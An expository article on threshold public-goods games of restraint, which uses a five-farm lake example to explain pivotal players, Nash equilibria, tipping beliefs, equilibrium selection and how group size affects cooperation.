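# Threshold public goods and collective-risk games: restraint that works only if enough actors hold back

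## What a threshold game of restraint is

In a threshold game, a group gets a shared benefit if and only if enough of its members contribute something, such as money or effort. In a game of restraint, members contribute by giving up the profit they could have made from an activity that harms everyone once too many engage in it. Political scientists and economists worked out much of the basic theory in the 1980s, using examples such as committee votes, lighthouses and drowning swimmers. Biologists and climate researchers later adopted it.

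In a simple example, five farms surround a lake. Each farm earns more if it uses a cheap fertiliser, which washes into the water. The lake can absorb one farm's runoff, but runoff from two or more turns it foul for everybody, so it stays clean only if at least four farms hold back. A clean lake is worth 1 to each farm, and a farm that holds back gives up 0.2 in profit. The numbers are invented, but lakes are a stock case in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes lakeside residents who must do without fertiliser, and *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (Hovi 1986) quotes Taylor and Ward on lakes and fisheries that keep most of their value until exploitation passes a critical rate, then lose it catastrophically.

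A farm's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four farms hold back. Zero is the payoff for a farm that uses the fertiliser when the lake is foul.

| Other farms that hold back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This farm holds back | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| This farm goes ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from holding back | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

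The bottom row is the difference between the two rows above it, and most of the theory follows from it. Restraint wastes 0.2 if two or fewer of the others hold back, because the lake is lost anyway, or if all four do, because the lake is safe anyway. Restraint is worth 0.8 only when exactly three others hold back, because the farm's own choice then decides whether the lake is saved.

Three numbers describe the game: *n*, the number of players; *k*, the number who must hold back; and *c*, the cost of holding back as a share of each player's benefit from success. Here *n* = 5, *k* = 4 and *c* = 0.2. A player is *pivotal* when exactly *k* − 1 of the others hold back. Leo's *Complainer's Dilemma* studies the same structure in an office that fixes a problem only after enough people complain, and the same reasoning applies here. A player who holds back always bears the cost but changes the outcome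 only when pivotal. So a farm that is unsure about its neighbours should hold back if it thinks its chance of being pivotal is greater than *c*, or one in five in this case.

A *pure strategy* is a definite choice to hold back or to go ahead. A *mixed strategy* is to hold back with some probability *p*. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. All five farms going ahead is a Nash equilibrium, because a single farm that held back would lose 0.2 and save nothing. Exactly four holding back is also an equilibrium, because each of the four is pivotal and the fifth already has the best result in the table. There are five such outcomes, one for each farm that could be the one to go ahead, and every farm prefers any of them to all five going ahead. Restraint by all five is not an equilibrium, because any one farm would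 gain by going ahead while the other four were still enough. The game can also have equilibria in mixed strategies.

### Volunteers, stag hunters and prisoners

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) classifies games of this kind by the signs in the bottom row. For the lake, the signs are minus, minus, minus, plus, minus, which is enough to show how the game is related to better-known games. Changing *k* moves the plus sign along the row, and a large enough rise in *c* removes it.

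| Game with five players | Gain from holding back, for 0 to 4 others who do | Best choice if all others go ahead | Best choice if all others hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma (*k* = 1) | + − − − − | Hold back | Go ahead |
| The lake (*k* = 4) | − − − + − | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Stag hunt (*k* = 5) | − − − − + | Go ahead | Hold back |
| Prisoner's dilemma | − − − − − | Go ahead | Go ahead |

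Suppose first that one abstaining farm were enough to save the lake. This is the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann (1985) introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a distinct kind of trap. Everyone loses if nobody volunteers, but each player would rather someone else did it. No player has a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best whatever the others do. In an example Hovi takes from Henry Hamburger, people on a dock see someone drowning, and a second rescuer would get wet without helping. Any player can guarantee the good by supplying it alone. With a higher threshold, no player can do this, and Hovi thinks that makes success less likely, other things equal.

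With two players, the volunteer's dilemma becomes the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver should swerve if the other will not, and drive on if the other will. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2024) equates the two games for a version in which volunteers split the cost. Splitting changes the payoffs slightly but not a driver's best response to the other. If each volunteer bears a cost of 0.2 in full, a driver who swerves gets 0.8 whatever the other does. If they split the cost, two drivers who both swerve get 0.9 each and one who swerves alone gets 0.8, which is the usual ranking in chicken.

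At the other end, if the lake is so fragile that all five farms must hold back, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's two-hunter example, the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and the hare 3, so a hunter who goes after the stag gives up 3 for a chance at 4, and *c* is 0.75. Hovi's many-player example, taken from Russell Hardin, is closer to restraint. A street enjoys a quiet Sunday morning only if no resident mows the lawn. Nobody can free ride, since nobody can mow and have silence too, but the residents have to trust each other. A resident who wrongly suspects even one neighbour of caring more about the lawn than the quiet has no reason to hold back, and the whole street may end up mowing.

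The lake lies between these two, with a threshold above one and below *n*. Hovi calls this range the "voting game", after a committee faction that needs a certain number of its members to turn up, and points out that the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt are its two end cases. The table above suggests why people easily mistake an in-between game for a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, a farm does better to go ahead when every other farm holds back and when none does. The games differ only in a single column in the middle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a voter reasons that one vote is futile if few comrades vote and superfluous if many do. If every member of a group reasons like that, nobody holds back, as in the prisoner's dilemma, although restraint by exactly four would have been stable.

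In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by going ahead whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if all had held back. When *c* exceeds 1, going ahead is also dominant in a threshold game, because even a pivotal player would lose by holding back. But the players would not be better off if all held back. If all five farms did so at a cost of 1.1 each, each would be left with −0.1, which is worse than the zero they get when they all go ahead. The group's total payoff can still be higher when only some hold back. If four farms hold back at that cost, they lose 0.1 each and the fifth gains 1, so the group is 0.6 ahead. The fifth farm could compensate the other four and still gain, but without compensation no farm has a reason to be one of the four.

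A shared cost can produce the full dilemma. In Hovi's example, the fishermen who sign up to fund a lighthouse split its cost equally, and the total is more than the lighthouse is worth to any one of them. Suppose it costs 1.1, is worth 1 to each of five fishermen, and gets built if at least one signs. If all five sign, each pays 0.22 and is 0.78 better off. But a fisherman who expects someone else to sign does better by staying out, and one who expects nobody else to sign would lose 0.1 by paying alone, so nobody signs. Hovi finds this somewhat surprising, since splitting the bill seems like it would encourage cooperation.

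The more familiar kind of prisoner's dilemma arises when the benefit of restraint rises smoothly with the number of players who hold back. If the lake had no critical level, each farm that held back might make the water a little cleaner, by an amount worth 0.15 to every farm, while restraint still cost 0.2. No farm would ever be pivotal for a benefit larger than 0.15, so each would lose 0.05 by holding back, however many others did. Yet if all five held back, each would be 0.55 better off than if none did. Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, stress how different the two structures are, since the smooth game has one equilibrium, in which nobody contributes, while the threshold game has a great many.

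The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the benefit really has a step, though the step need not be sharp. Hovi treats lumpiness as a matter of degree, and Peña and colleagues show that an S-shaped benefit, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, can produce the same pattern of outcomes as a clean threshold. Suppose the first farm to hold back adds 0.05 to everyone's benefit, the second 0.1, the third 0.15, the fourth 0.6 and the fifth 0.1. If holding back costs 0.2, the fourth contribution is still the only one worth making, and the signs are the same as in the lake game. On a flatter curve, where no single contribution adds more than 0.2, there is no plus sign.

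### Restraint counted as a contribution

Most of the theory is about people who contribute to something. A farm that holds back doesn't contribute in the ordinary sense, but the same mathematics applies.

Each of the five farms either holds back or goes ahead, so "at least four hold back" means the same as "fewer than two go ahead". In general, among *n* actors, "at least *k* hold back" means the same as "fewer than *n* − *k* + 1 go ahead".

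We can describe the lake as a harm by setting a farm's payoff to zero when it abstains from fertiliser and the lake is clean. Using fertiliser adds 0.2 to the payoff, and a foul lake subtracts 1.

| | Fewer than two farms go ahead | Two or more go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| This farm holds back | 0 | −1 |
| This farm goes ahead | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Adding 0.8 to each of the four entries gives 0.8, −0.2, 1 and 0, the payoffs in the first table. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the differences between them, and a player's choice depends only on those differences. So the farm that gives up a profit to avert a harm is playing the same game as the farm that pays a fee to obtain a benefit.

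Spiller and Bolle call this a "strategically neutral transformation". Their example of the harmful version is carbon dioxide, supposing that damage is bearable below some level of emissions and catastrophic above it. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013), which presents a biological model of volunteering, treats the absence of the good as a loss to every member of the group, but adds that the payoffs could equally well be described as a benefit from its presence. Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman (1998), in *Public good provision and public bad prevention*, also take the two descriptions to be strategically equivalent, although the participants in their experiment came to treat them differently after about five rounds.

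Describing the game by who goes ahead instead of who holds back swaps the two ends of the scale, which causes confusion. If everyone must hold back to prevent the harm, one actor who goes ahead is enough to cause it. If one abstainer is enough to prevent the harm, it happens only when everyone goes ahead. "It only takes one" can therefore describe a stag hunt, where one actor can cause the harm, or a volunteer's dilemma, where one abstainer can prevent it.

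The equivalence also depends on two features of the lake game. The first is that a clean lake is worth as much to a farm that holds back as to one that does not. Many commons lack this feature. A herdsman who keeps his cow off the shared pasture gets little from the good grass, which mostly benefits those who still graze. The second is that a farm that holds back in vain loses no more than its 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a class of cases, due to Philip Pettit, in which an actor that holds back in vain could lose far more. If all states but one disarm, the one that kept its weapons can subjugate the others, who are then worse off than if nobody had disarmed. A threshold game that requires unanimity has no such outcome, because a lone holdout spoils the result for itself as well. Where one actor's restraint gives a rival power over it, the payoff table needs another entry, and conclusions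 from the plain game may not carry over.

Researchers have studied three main forms of threshold game. In all-or-nothing games, each player makes a fixed contribution or none, and the good is provided if enough players contribute. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analysed games of this kind. In provision-point games, each player decides how much to give, and the good is provided once the total reaches a fixed sum, the provision point. In collective-risk games, players give towards a common target, and a group that misses it has a stated probability of losing whatever its members kept for themselves.

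## Equilibria when k of n players must hold back

The game that Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed is the lake with letters in place of numbers. The *n* players are identical, all of them know *n*, *k* and *c*, and each decides without seeing what the others decide. The benefit is 1 and *c* lies between 0 and 1. A player who holds back doesn't recover the cost if the group falls short. (A version with refunds has additional equilibria.)

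In any pure-strategy equilibrium with *k* above 1, either nobody holds back or exactly *k* players do. If some players hold back but fewer than *k*, each of them makes a sacrifice that achieves nothing. If more than *k* hold back, any one of them could stop without endangering the benefit.

When all five farms hold back but only four are needed, any one of them can stop and the lake will still survive, as long as the other four continue. All five therefore have the same reason to stop, and if two of them do, the lake is lost.

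There are C(*n*, *k*) equilibria in which exactly *k* players hold back, one for each way to choose *k* players out of *n*. The lake has only 5, but a game with ten players and a threshold of five has 252. Dufwenberg and Patel (2015), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, point out that all these equilibria are strict, as is the one where nobody holds back, meaning that a player who switches alone is worse off. When four farms hold back, each of the four would lose 0.8 by switching alone, and the fifth would lose 0.2 by holding back too.

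So once the players know which *k* of them are to hold back, no one gains by deviating. But they may have no way of knowing. In Dufwenberg and Patel's example, a boss emails the staff because exactly two of them are needed as union representatives. Volunteering makes sense for an employee only if exactly one colleague volunteers, and everyone else who got the email faces the same problem.

When players are indistinguishable, it is natural to look for equilibria in which they all use the same strategy. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, consider only these symmetric equilibria, and acknowledge that this further simplifies an already stark model. The restriction is a poor fit for groups that meet repeatedly, since their members can settle into different roles.

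It also leaves out many equilibria in which some players make a definite choice and others randomise. For four players and a threshold of two or three, Bolle (2017), in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection*, counts up to 24. In the lake example, one farm could always hold back while each of the other four does so with probability 0.92.

### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose that each of the other players holds back with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Holding back pays, as at the lake, if the probability of being pivotal is at least *c*. That probability is

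C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The first term counts the ways to pick *k* − 1 players from the other *n* − 1. The rest is the chance that those players all hold back while the remaining *n* − *k* all go ahead. For a farm at the lake, exactly three of the four neighbours must hold back, which can happen in four ways, so the formula comes to 4*p*³(1 − *p*).

| Chance that each other farm holds back | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
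|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being pivotal | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Expected gain from holding back | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.22 | +0.09 | −0.20 |

When *k* is above 1 and below *n*, the chance of being pivotal has a single peak, at *p* = (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). The logarithm of the formula rises and falls wherever the formula does, and its slope is (*k* − 1)/*p* − (*n* − *k*)/(1 − *p*). As *p* increases, the first fraction shrinks and the second grows, so the slope changes from positive to negative only once, where the two fractions are equal. For the lake, the peak is at three quarters, because exactly three of the four neighbours are most likely to hold back when each does so three times in four.

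A player will randomise only if both choices are equally good, so in any symmetric equilibrium with *p* strictly between 0 and 1, the chance of being pivotal must equal *c*. If *c* is below the peak of the curve, two values of *p* meet this condition, one on each side of the peak. If *c* is above the peak, no value does.

*p* = 0 is also always an equilibrium, because nobody is pivotal when nobody else holds back. *p* = 1 is not an equilibrium, because a player who is sure all the others will hold back does better to go ahead. The game therefore has either one or three symmetric equilibria, except in the borderline case where the line touches the peak, when it has two.

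The height of the peak is the *critical cost*. For the lake it is 4 × (3/4)³ × 1/4 = 27/64, or about 0.42. Restraint costs 0.2, which is below this, so there are three symmetric equilibria. The lake stays clean if four or five farms hold back, which happens with probability 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

| Probability that each farm holds back | 0 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lake stays clean | 0 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
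| Expected payoff for each farm | 0 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

As the cost of restraint rises, the line moves up and the two crossings get closer together. At a cost of 0.4 they are at 0.68 and 0.82, and the better equilibrium keeps the lake clean 77% of the time. At the critical cost they meet at 0.75, where the chance of a clean lake is still 63%. Above that cost, the only symmetric equilibrium is the one where nobody holds back, so a small increase in cost can cut the chance of a clean lake from 63% to zero.

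The critical cost applies only to symmetric equilibria. Exactly four farms holding back remains an equilibrium for any cost below 1. At a cost of 0.5, each of the four would gain 0.5 overall if they knew they were the four. The farms could still save the lake, but they would need a way to decide which one would not hold back.

### The tipping belief

Farms are unlikely to stay at the equilibrium of 0.45. Suppose each farm thinks its neighbours hold back with probability 0.44. Its chance of being pivotal is then 0.19, slightly less than the cost, so it does better to go ahead. As fewer farms hold back, the chance of being pivotal falls further, until nobody holds back. If each farm instead thinks the probability is 0.5, its chance of being pivotal is 0.25, so it does better to hold back, and *p* rises as more farms do so.

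The middle equilibrium is thus a *tipping belief*. Restraint breaks down if farms expect less of it from each other than this, and grows if they expect somewhat more.

*p* stops rising at 0.94. Above that, a farm is so likely to have four abstaining neighbours that its own restraint is usually unnecessary. At 0.97, for example, the chance of being pivotal is only 0.11, so some farms return to the fertiliser and *p* falls. Nöldeke and Peña note that the upper equilibrium is stable under the standard dynamics of evolutionary game theory, such as the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. The equilibrium at zero is also stable.

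These dynamics assume gradual change. If all five farms responded at once to a shared belief of 0.5, all five would hold back. Each would then see that it wasn't needed and go ahead the next season. After that, the lake would stay foul, since no farm gains by holding back alone.

A probability of 0.94 can arise even if no farmer chooses at random. If farms differ slightly in costs that only they know, each farmer can make a definite choice that looks random to the neighbours. Nöldeke and Peña cite a result of this kind by Kalandrakis.

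Larger differences in cost that everyone can see complicate the analysis. Spiller and Bolle work out the equilibria for four players with a threshold of three, whose costs run from 0.225 to 0.3 of their benefit. In the upper equilibrium, the player with the lowest cost contributes with probability 0.83 and the one with the highest cost with probability 0.96. This counterintuitive order follows from the pivot condition. A player with a higher cost randomises only if it is more likely to be pivotal, and near the top of the range that requires the *other* players to contribute less often. When Spiller and Bolle spread the costs from 0.1 to 0.4, no equilibrium remained in which all four players randomise. The exact figures for the lake are therefore not a reliable forecast for players who visibly differ.

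### The cost of trying to free ride

In the upper equilibrium, each farm expects to get 0.78, less than the 0.8 it would get if all five always held back, even though one of the five would then be giving up its profit for nothing. *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games* (Bolle, 2014) shows why. A player who holds back can never get more than 1 − *c*. In a mixed equilibrium, a player who randomises expects the same from going ahead as from holding back, so it can't expect more than 1 − *c* either.

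At the lake, all five farms hold back 73% of the time in this equilibrium, so usually one farm's restraint is unnecessary. Another 3% of the time, two or more farms don't hold back and the lake is lost. Bolle concludes that players who would otherwise randomise can be better off under a rule that requires everyone to contribute, even if not all contributions are needed. The loss from unnecessary contributions is smaller than the loss from failed attempts at free riding.

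The table shows how the symmetric equilibria change with the threshold when there are five farms and restraint costs 0.2.

| Farms that must hold back | Tipping belief | Best symmetric equilibrium | Chance of success there | Payoff for each farm there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
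| 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

When one farm is enough, there is no tipping belief, because a farm that expects none of its neighbours to hold back will still do so. When all five are needed, full restraint is an equilibrium.

But the tipping belief rises with each row of the table. If the farms raised the threshold from four to all five, their best outcome would improve from 0.78 to 0.8, but they would need more confidence in each other to reach it, because restraint would break down at any belief below 0.67. Bolle's result compares equilibria and doesn't establish whether the players will reach the good one.

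### Does a threshold remove the free-rider problem?

Threshold games have a reputation for being easier than the prisoner's dilemma, because the players only have to coordinate. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Without a threshold, each player does best by going ahead whatever the others do, so restraint is never an equilibrium.
2. With a threshold, a pivotal player gains 1 by holding back and pays only *c*, so holding back is the better choice.
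3. There are therefore outcomes in which enough players hold back and none of them would gain by leaving alone.
4. Every player prefers any of these outcomes to the one where nobody holds back.
5. So the players only need to expect one of the good outcomes, and nobody has to force them to keep to it.

The first four steps are sound if the benefit is smooth in the game without a threshold and the cost is below 1 in the game with one. Myatt and Wallace (2005) follow this reasoning in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods* and ask whether a group should create a threshold where none exists. Their motivating example is a committee whose members would rather skip meetings. A quorum voids any decision made by too small a meeting, so each member's attendance can matter.

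The same device works on the lake with no critical level, where restraint cost a farm 0.2 and added only 0.15 to each farm's benefit. Suppose a rule wiped out the whole benefit unless all five farms held back. If four did so, the fifth would be pivotal for a benefit of 0.75 and would hold back too, making restraint by all five an equilibrium. But everyone going ahead would still be an equilibrium, so the farms could get stuck there, and if only four held back, the benefit from their restraint would be destroyed. Myatt and Wallace also mention Holmström's objection that a team would not throw away its own output, so an outsider would have to do it.

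The argument fails at the fifth step because "one of the good outcomes" leaves open which one. The lake game has five, and each farm prefers the one where it can use the fertiliser and gets 1 while its neighbours get 0.8. A farm that could convince the others it would use the fertiliser regardless would get its preferred outcome. Dufwenberg and Patel distinguish the efficiency problem, that the players may all end up contributing nothing, from the coordination problem, that there are many ways to succeed. The coordination problem involves more than matching expectations, because the players prefer different outcomes.

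Barrett and Dannenberg study what they call tipping games, which fit the optimistic argument better. No player wants to contribute below the tipping point, and every player does above it. At the lake, by contrast, the fifth farm has less reason to hold back once four others do. Unless *k* = *n*, restraint by others can make a player's own restraint less worthwhile.

A threshold turns the free-rider problem into a pure coordination problem only when everyone is needed. When fewer are needed, *n* − *k* players can go ahead without the group missing the threshold, and every player wants to be one of them. With five players, a threshold of five and a cost of 0.5, full restraint is a symmetric equilibrium. Lowering the threshold to four at the same cost makes the task easier, but it leaves no symmetric equilibrium with any restraint, because each player is tempted to be the one who goes ahead.

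Dufwenberg and Patel ask whether reciprocity, the wish to be kind to those who are kind, could determine who contributes. Without refunds, reciprocity does not change the pure-strategy equilibria. When exactly the required number of players contribute, a player who stays out cannot return their kindness, because another contribution would not benefit them.

That changes if the volunteers share the work. In one example, two of three players must volunteer. A third volunteer reduces each person's share, and a lone volunteer has no work to do. Two of the players are friends. If one friend and the outsider volunteer, the other friend wants to join to reduce the first friend's share. Once all three have volunteered, the outsider would rather leave. The only strict equilibrium is the one in which only the two friends volunteer.

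This seems less promising for restraint, at least in cases like the lake. A farm that holds back needlessly doesn't reduce the profit its neighbours give up.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

If a game has several equilibria, predicting what players will do requires a rule for choosing among them. The two best-known rules come from Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if every player does better in it than in any other equilibrium. *Risk dominance* favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. Myatt and Wallace explain that in a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant action is the one that is best if the other player is equally likely to make either choice.

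Payoff dominance and risk dominance can select different equilibria even in the simplest stag hunt. Suppose two farms share a pond that stays clean only if both hold back. Both holding back is payoff dominant whenever the cost is below 1. But a farm that thinks its neighbour is as likely as not to hold back has a 50% chance of being pivotal, so restraint is risk dominant only if the cost is below 0.5. The cost is 0.75 in the Stanford Encyclopedia's stag hunt, so payoff dominance selects the stag and risk dominance selects the hare.

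*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) gives the best-known argument for risk dominance. In a *global game*, each player gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs. Suppose the two farms at the pond each estimate the cost of restraint in this way. A farm whose estimate is well above 1 won't hold back, whatever it expects its neighbour to do.

If a farm's estimate is close to 1, its neighbour's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is roughly an even chance that the neighbour will go ahead. Restraint then brings an expected benefit of about 0.5 at a cost of nearly 1, so this farm goes ahead too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower estimates, and so on down to 0.5. If the cost could also be negative, so that restraint paid for itself, similar reasoning would work upwards from the lowest estimates, and farms would hold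 back at any cost below 0.5. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that as the errors shrink towards zero, players in any game with two players and two choices follow risk dominance.

According to *Group size as selection device*, the same two economists extended the result to stag hunts with any finite number of players. The result doesn't apply to the lake, however. Bolle explains that the general version of the argument requires *strategic complements*, meaning that more restraint by others always makes restraint more attractive. When *k* is below *n*, this condition fails once enough others hold back. He contrasts this with speculators attacking a currency, who may also need a minimum number to succeed. Only those who join the attack profit from it, so nobody gains by leaving it to others.

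A different approach does apply to the lake. In it, players reconsider their choices one at a time, usually switching to whatever is better for them but sometimes making a mistake. Myatt and Wallace, in *The Evolution of Collective Action*, study such a process in the threshold game and find that, when the players are identical, success depends on the cost, the benefit and the number of players required.

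Their 2005 paper gives a simple way to find the long-run outcome when mistakes are rare. For each outcome, the method takes the benefit to one player and subtracts the costs of all the players who hold back. Players spend nearly all their time at the outcome where this figure is highest. The figure is 1 − *kc* when exactly *k* players hold back and 0 when none do, so restraint prevails if *kc* is less than 1, meaning that one player's benefit exceeds the combined costs of all *k*. With two players who are both needed, *c* must be below 0.5, which is also the condition for risk dominance.

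The lake passes the test because four farms giving up 0.2 each would give up 0.8 in total. If restraint cost 0.3, the total would be 1.2 and the farms would spend nearly all their time with a foul lake, even though all of them would be better off if four held back. Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives a different answer at that cost. Bolle works out that it selects the best symmetric equilibrium in a symmetric threshold game, so each farm would hold back with probability 0.90 and the lake would stay clean 91% of the time. The two approaches disagree about the lake for any cost between 0.25 and the critical cost of 0.42.

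Spiller and Bolle point out that as the threshold rises, players should contribute more often under payoff dominance, since each of them is needed more, but less often under risk dominance, because each has to rely on more of the others. The table of thresholds for five farms shows both tendencies, since the best equilibrium and the tipping belief both rise with the threshold.

Payoff dominance has a weakness of its own when *k* is below *n*. Harsanyi and Selten get a single answer for the lake only because they consider just the symmetric equilibria of symmetric games. Without that restriction, every farm would prefer any of the five outcomes with exactly four farms holding back, which pay at least 0.8, to the symmetric equilibrium, which pays 0.78. But each farm would most like to be the one that doesn't hold back, so payoff dominance cannot choose among the five. It gives a clear answer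 when everyone is needed and the players' interests coincide.

Harsanyi changed his mind about which selection rule should come first, and by 1995 he favoured risk dominance. Stag hunt experiments with groups of four mostly don't support him. In *Cooperation against all predictions*, Bolle and Spiller (2021) report four such games in which three prominent selection rules favour the equilibrium where nobody cooperates. People cooperated between 70.3% and 99.7% of the time. In all four games *k* = *n*, so no player could hope to free ride.

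## What happens when another player joins

Suppose a sixth farm opens on the lake. It uses the same fertiliser as the others, values clean water as much as they do and would also give up 0.2 by holding back. Whether its arrival makes the lake harder to save depends on what happens to the threshold.

"At least four must hold back" and "at most one may go ahead" were the same rule with five farms, but they differ with six. If the newcomer's land brings in a stream that dilutes one more farm's runoff, restraint by four farms is still enough and two may go ahead, so *k* stays at 4. If the lake can still absorb only one farm's runoff, five of the six must hold back, so *n* − *k* stays at 1.

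A fixed *k* suits jobs that need a certain number of people. A boat that takes four people to launch still takes four when another bystander turns up. A fixed *n* − *k* suits harms with a fixed tolerance. This is the more natural assumption for a lake, since most newcomers don't increase the amount of harm it can tolerate. The table gives the symmetric equilibria under both rules when restraint costs 0.2.

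| Farms that must hold back | Tipping belief | Best symmetric equilibrium | Chance of a clean lake there | Payoff for each farm there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

If the farms reach the best equilibrium, they do better when five of the six must hold back than when four must. But they need more confidence in each other to get there. Suppose each farm thinks its neighbours hold back half the time. Its chance of being pivotal is 0.31 if four must hold back, which is enough for it to do so, but only 0.16 if five must, so it goes ahead and restraint breaks down.

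### When the same number must hold back

Nöldeke and Peña find that, in the best symmetric equilibrium with *k* fixed above one, every additional player lowers the probability that each player holds back, the chance of success and the expected payoff. They see the fall in payoffs as confirming Mancur Olson's maxim, from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

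When a sixth farm joins, each farm holds back less often because it is less likely to be pivotal. Suppose all six still hold back with the old probability of 0.94. Each farm now has five neighbours, and it is pivotal only if exactly three of them hold back. Usually four or five do, so its chance of being pivotal drops from 0.2 to 0.03. A farm then does better on average by not holding back, so farms hold back less often until the probability reaches 0.80, where the chance of being pivotal is 0.2 again.

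It is less obvious that success should become less likely. Each farm is now less reliable, but there are more farms that might hold back. Hindriks and Pancs had concluded in 2002 that the overall effect could go either way. Nöldeke and Peña prove that in the best symmetric equilibrium the loss of reliability always outweighs the extra farm. (In the equilibrium at the tipping belief, they find that the chance of success can indeed move in either direction.)

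The proof starts with a farm that randomises. Its expected payoff is the same whether it uses the fertiliser or holds back, so that payoff equals the chance of getting a clean lake while using the fertiliser. This is the chance that at least four of its neighbours hold back.

| Neighbours who hold back | 4 of 5 must hold back | 4 of 6 must hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 2% | 6% |
| Exactly three | 20% | 20% |
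| Four or more | 78% | 74% |

The middle row can't change, because in equilibrium a farm's chance of being pivotal must equal the cost of holding back. The new farm shifts some of the remaining probability from outcomes where the lake is saved to outcomes where it is lost.

To show that it always moves that way, Nöldeke and Peña take each possible number of abstaining neighbours and divide its probability before the newcomer arrived by its probability afterwards. As the number of abstaining neighbours rises, this ratio climbs to a single peak and then falls. The ratio is exactly 1 at *k* − 1 neighbours. Its peak must be higher than 1, because the probabilities add up to one both before and after, so some outcomes must have been more likely before. A continuity argument shows that the ratio is still climbing at *k* − 1, so it is below 1 for every smaller number. Every outcome with too few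 abstaining neighbours has therefore become more likely.

The chance of success equals the expected payoff plus the expected cost of restraint, which is *p* times *c*. The expected payoff and *p* both fall when another player joins, so the chance of success falls too.

A larger group can even give up more in total and get a worse result. On average, 4.70 farms hold back in the group of five and 4.82 in the group of six, so the six together give up slightly more profit, yet they lose the lake 9% of the time instead of 3%. Nöldeke and Peña work out when the average number holding back keeps rising as groups get large. With a threshold of four, it keeps rising if restraint costs less than about 0.09, but at a cost of 0.2 it eventually declines.

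### The critical group size

Restraint may also vanish when one more player joins. Nöldeke and Peña give an example with a threshold of six and a cost of 0.2. With seven players, each holds back with probability 0.96 in the best symmetric equilibrium, and the group succeeds with probability 0.97. Both probabilities fall as the group grows, reaching about 0.25 and 0.47 with 22 players. With 23 players, the only symmetric equilibrium is the one in which nobody holds back.

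The 23rd player has this effect because the critical cost falls as the group grows. With more players, even the most favourable probability of holding back gives a lower chance that exactly five of the others will do so. This chance of being pivotal can just reach 0.2 with 22 players, but not with 23.

The lake has no such limit. With a threshold of four, the critical cost never drops below about 0.22, however many farms there are, so a good symmetric equilibrium always exists at a cost of 0.2. As the number of farms grows, each one's probability of holding back approaches zero, but the average number holding back settles at 3.9. The chance of a clean lake declines towards 55%, and the payoff declines towards 0.55, where a clean lake is worth 1.

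The volunteer's dilemma, where one abstaining farm is enough, differs in that the expected payoff stays at 0.8 in a group of any size. Any farm can guarantee itself 0.8 by holding back. The chance of success still falls, from 87% with five farms towards 80% in very large groups.

With *k* fixed at 4, the tipping belief in the table falls from 0.45 with five farms to 0.22 with ten. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that larger groups do better, because a farm with more neighbours needs less confidence in each of them to expect the same total. The number of neighbours it must expect to hold back rises slightly, from 1.8 in a group of five to 2.0 in a group of ten.

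### When the same number may go ahead

*The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) instead fixes the number of permitted defectors. For a given group size, this "shirker's dilemma" is the same as the threshold game. The two differ only when the group grows, because almost every newcomer must then hold back too.

One example is a hacker who scans an organisation for employees who have ignored security instructions. An attack needs more than one weak entry point to succeed, so the hacker strikes only if the number of careless employees exceeds a threshold. Hiring additional careful employees doesn't make up for the careless ones.

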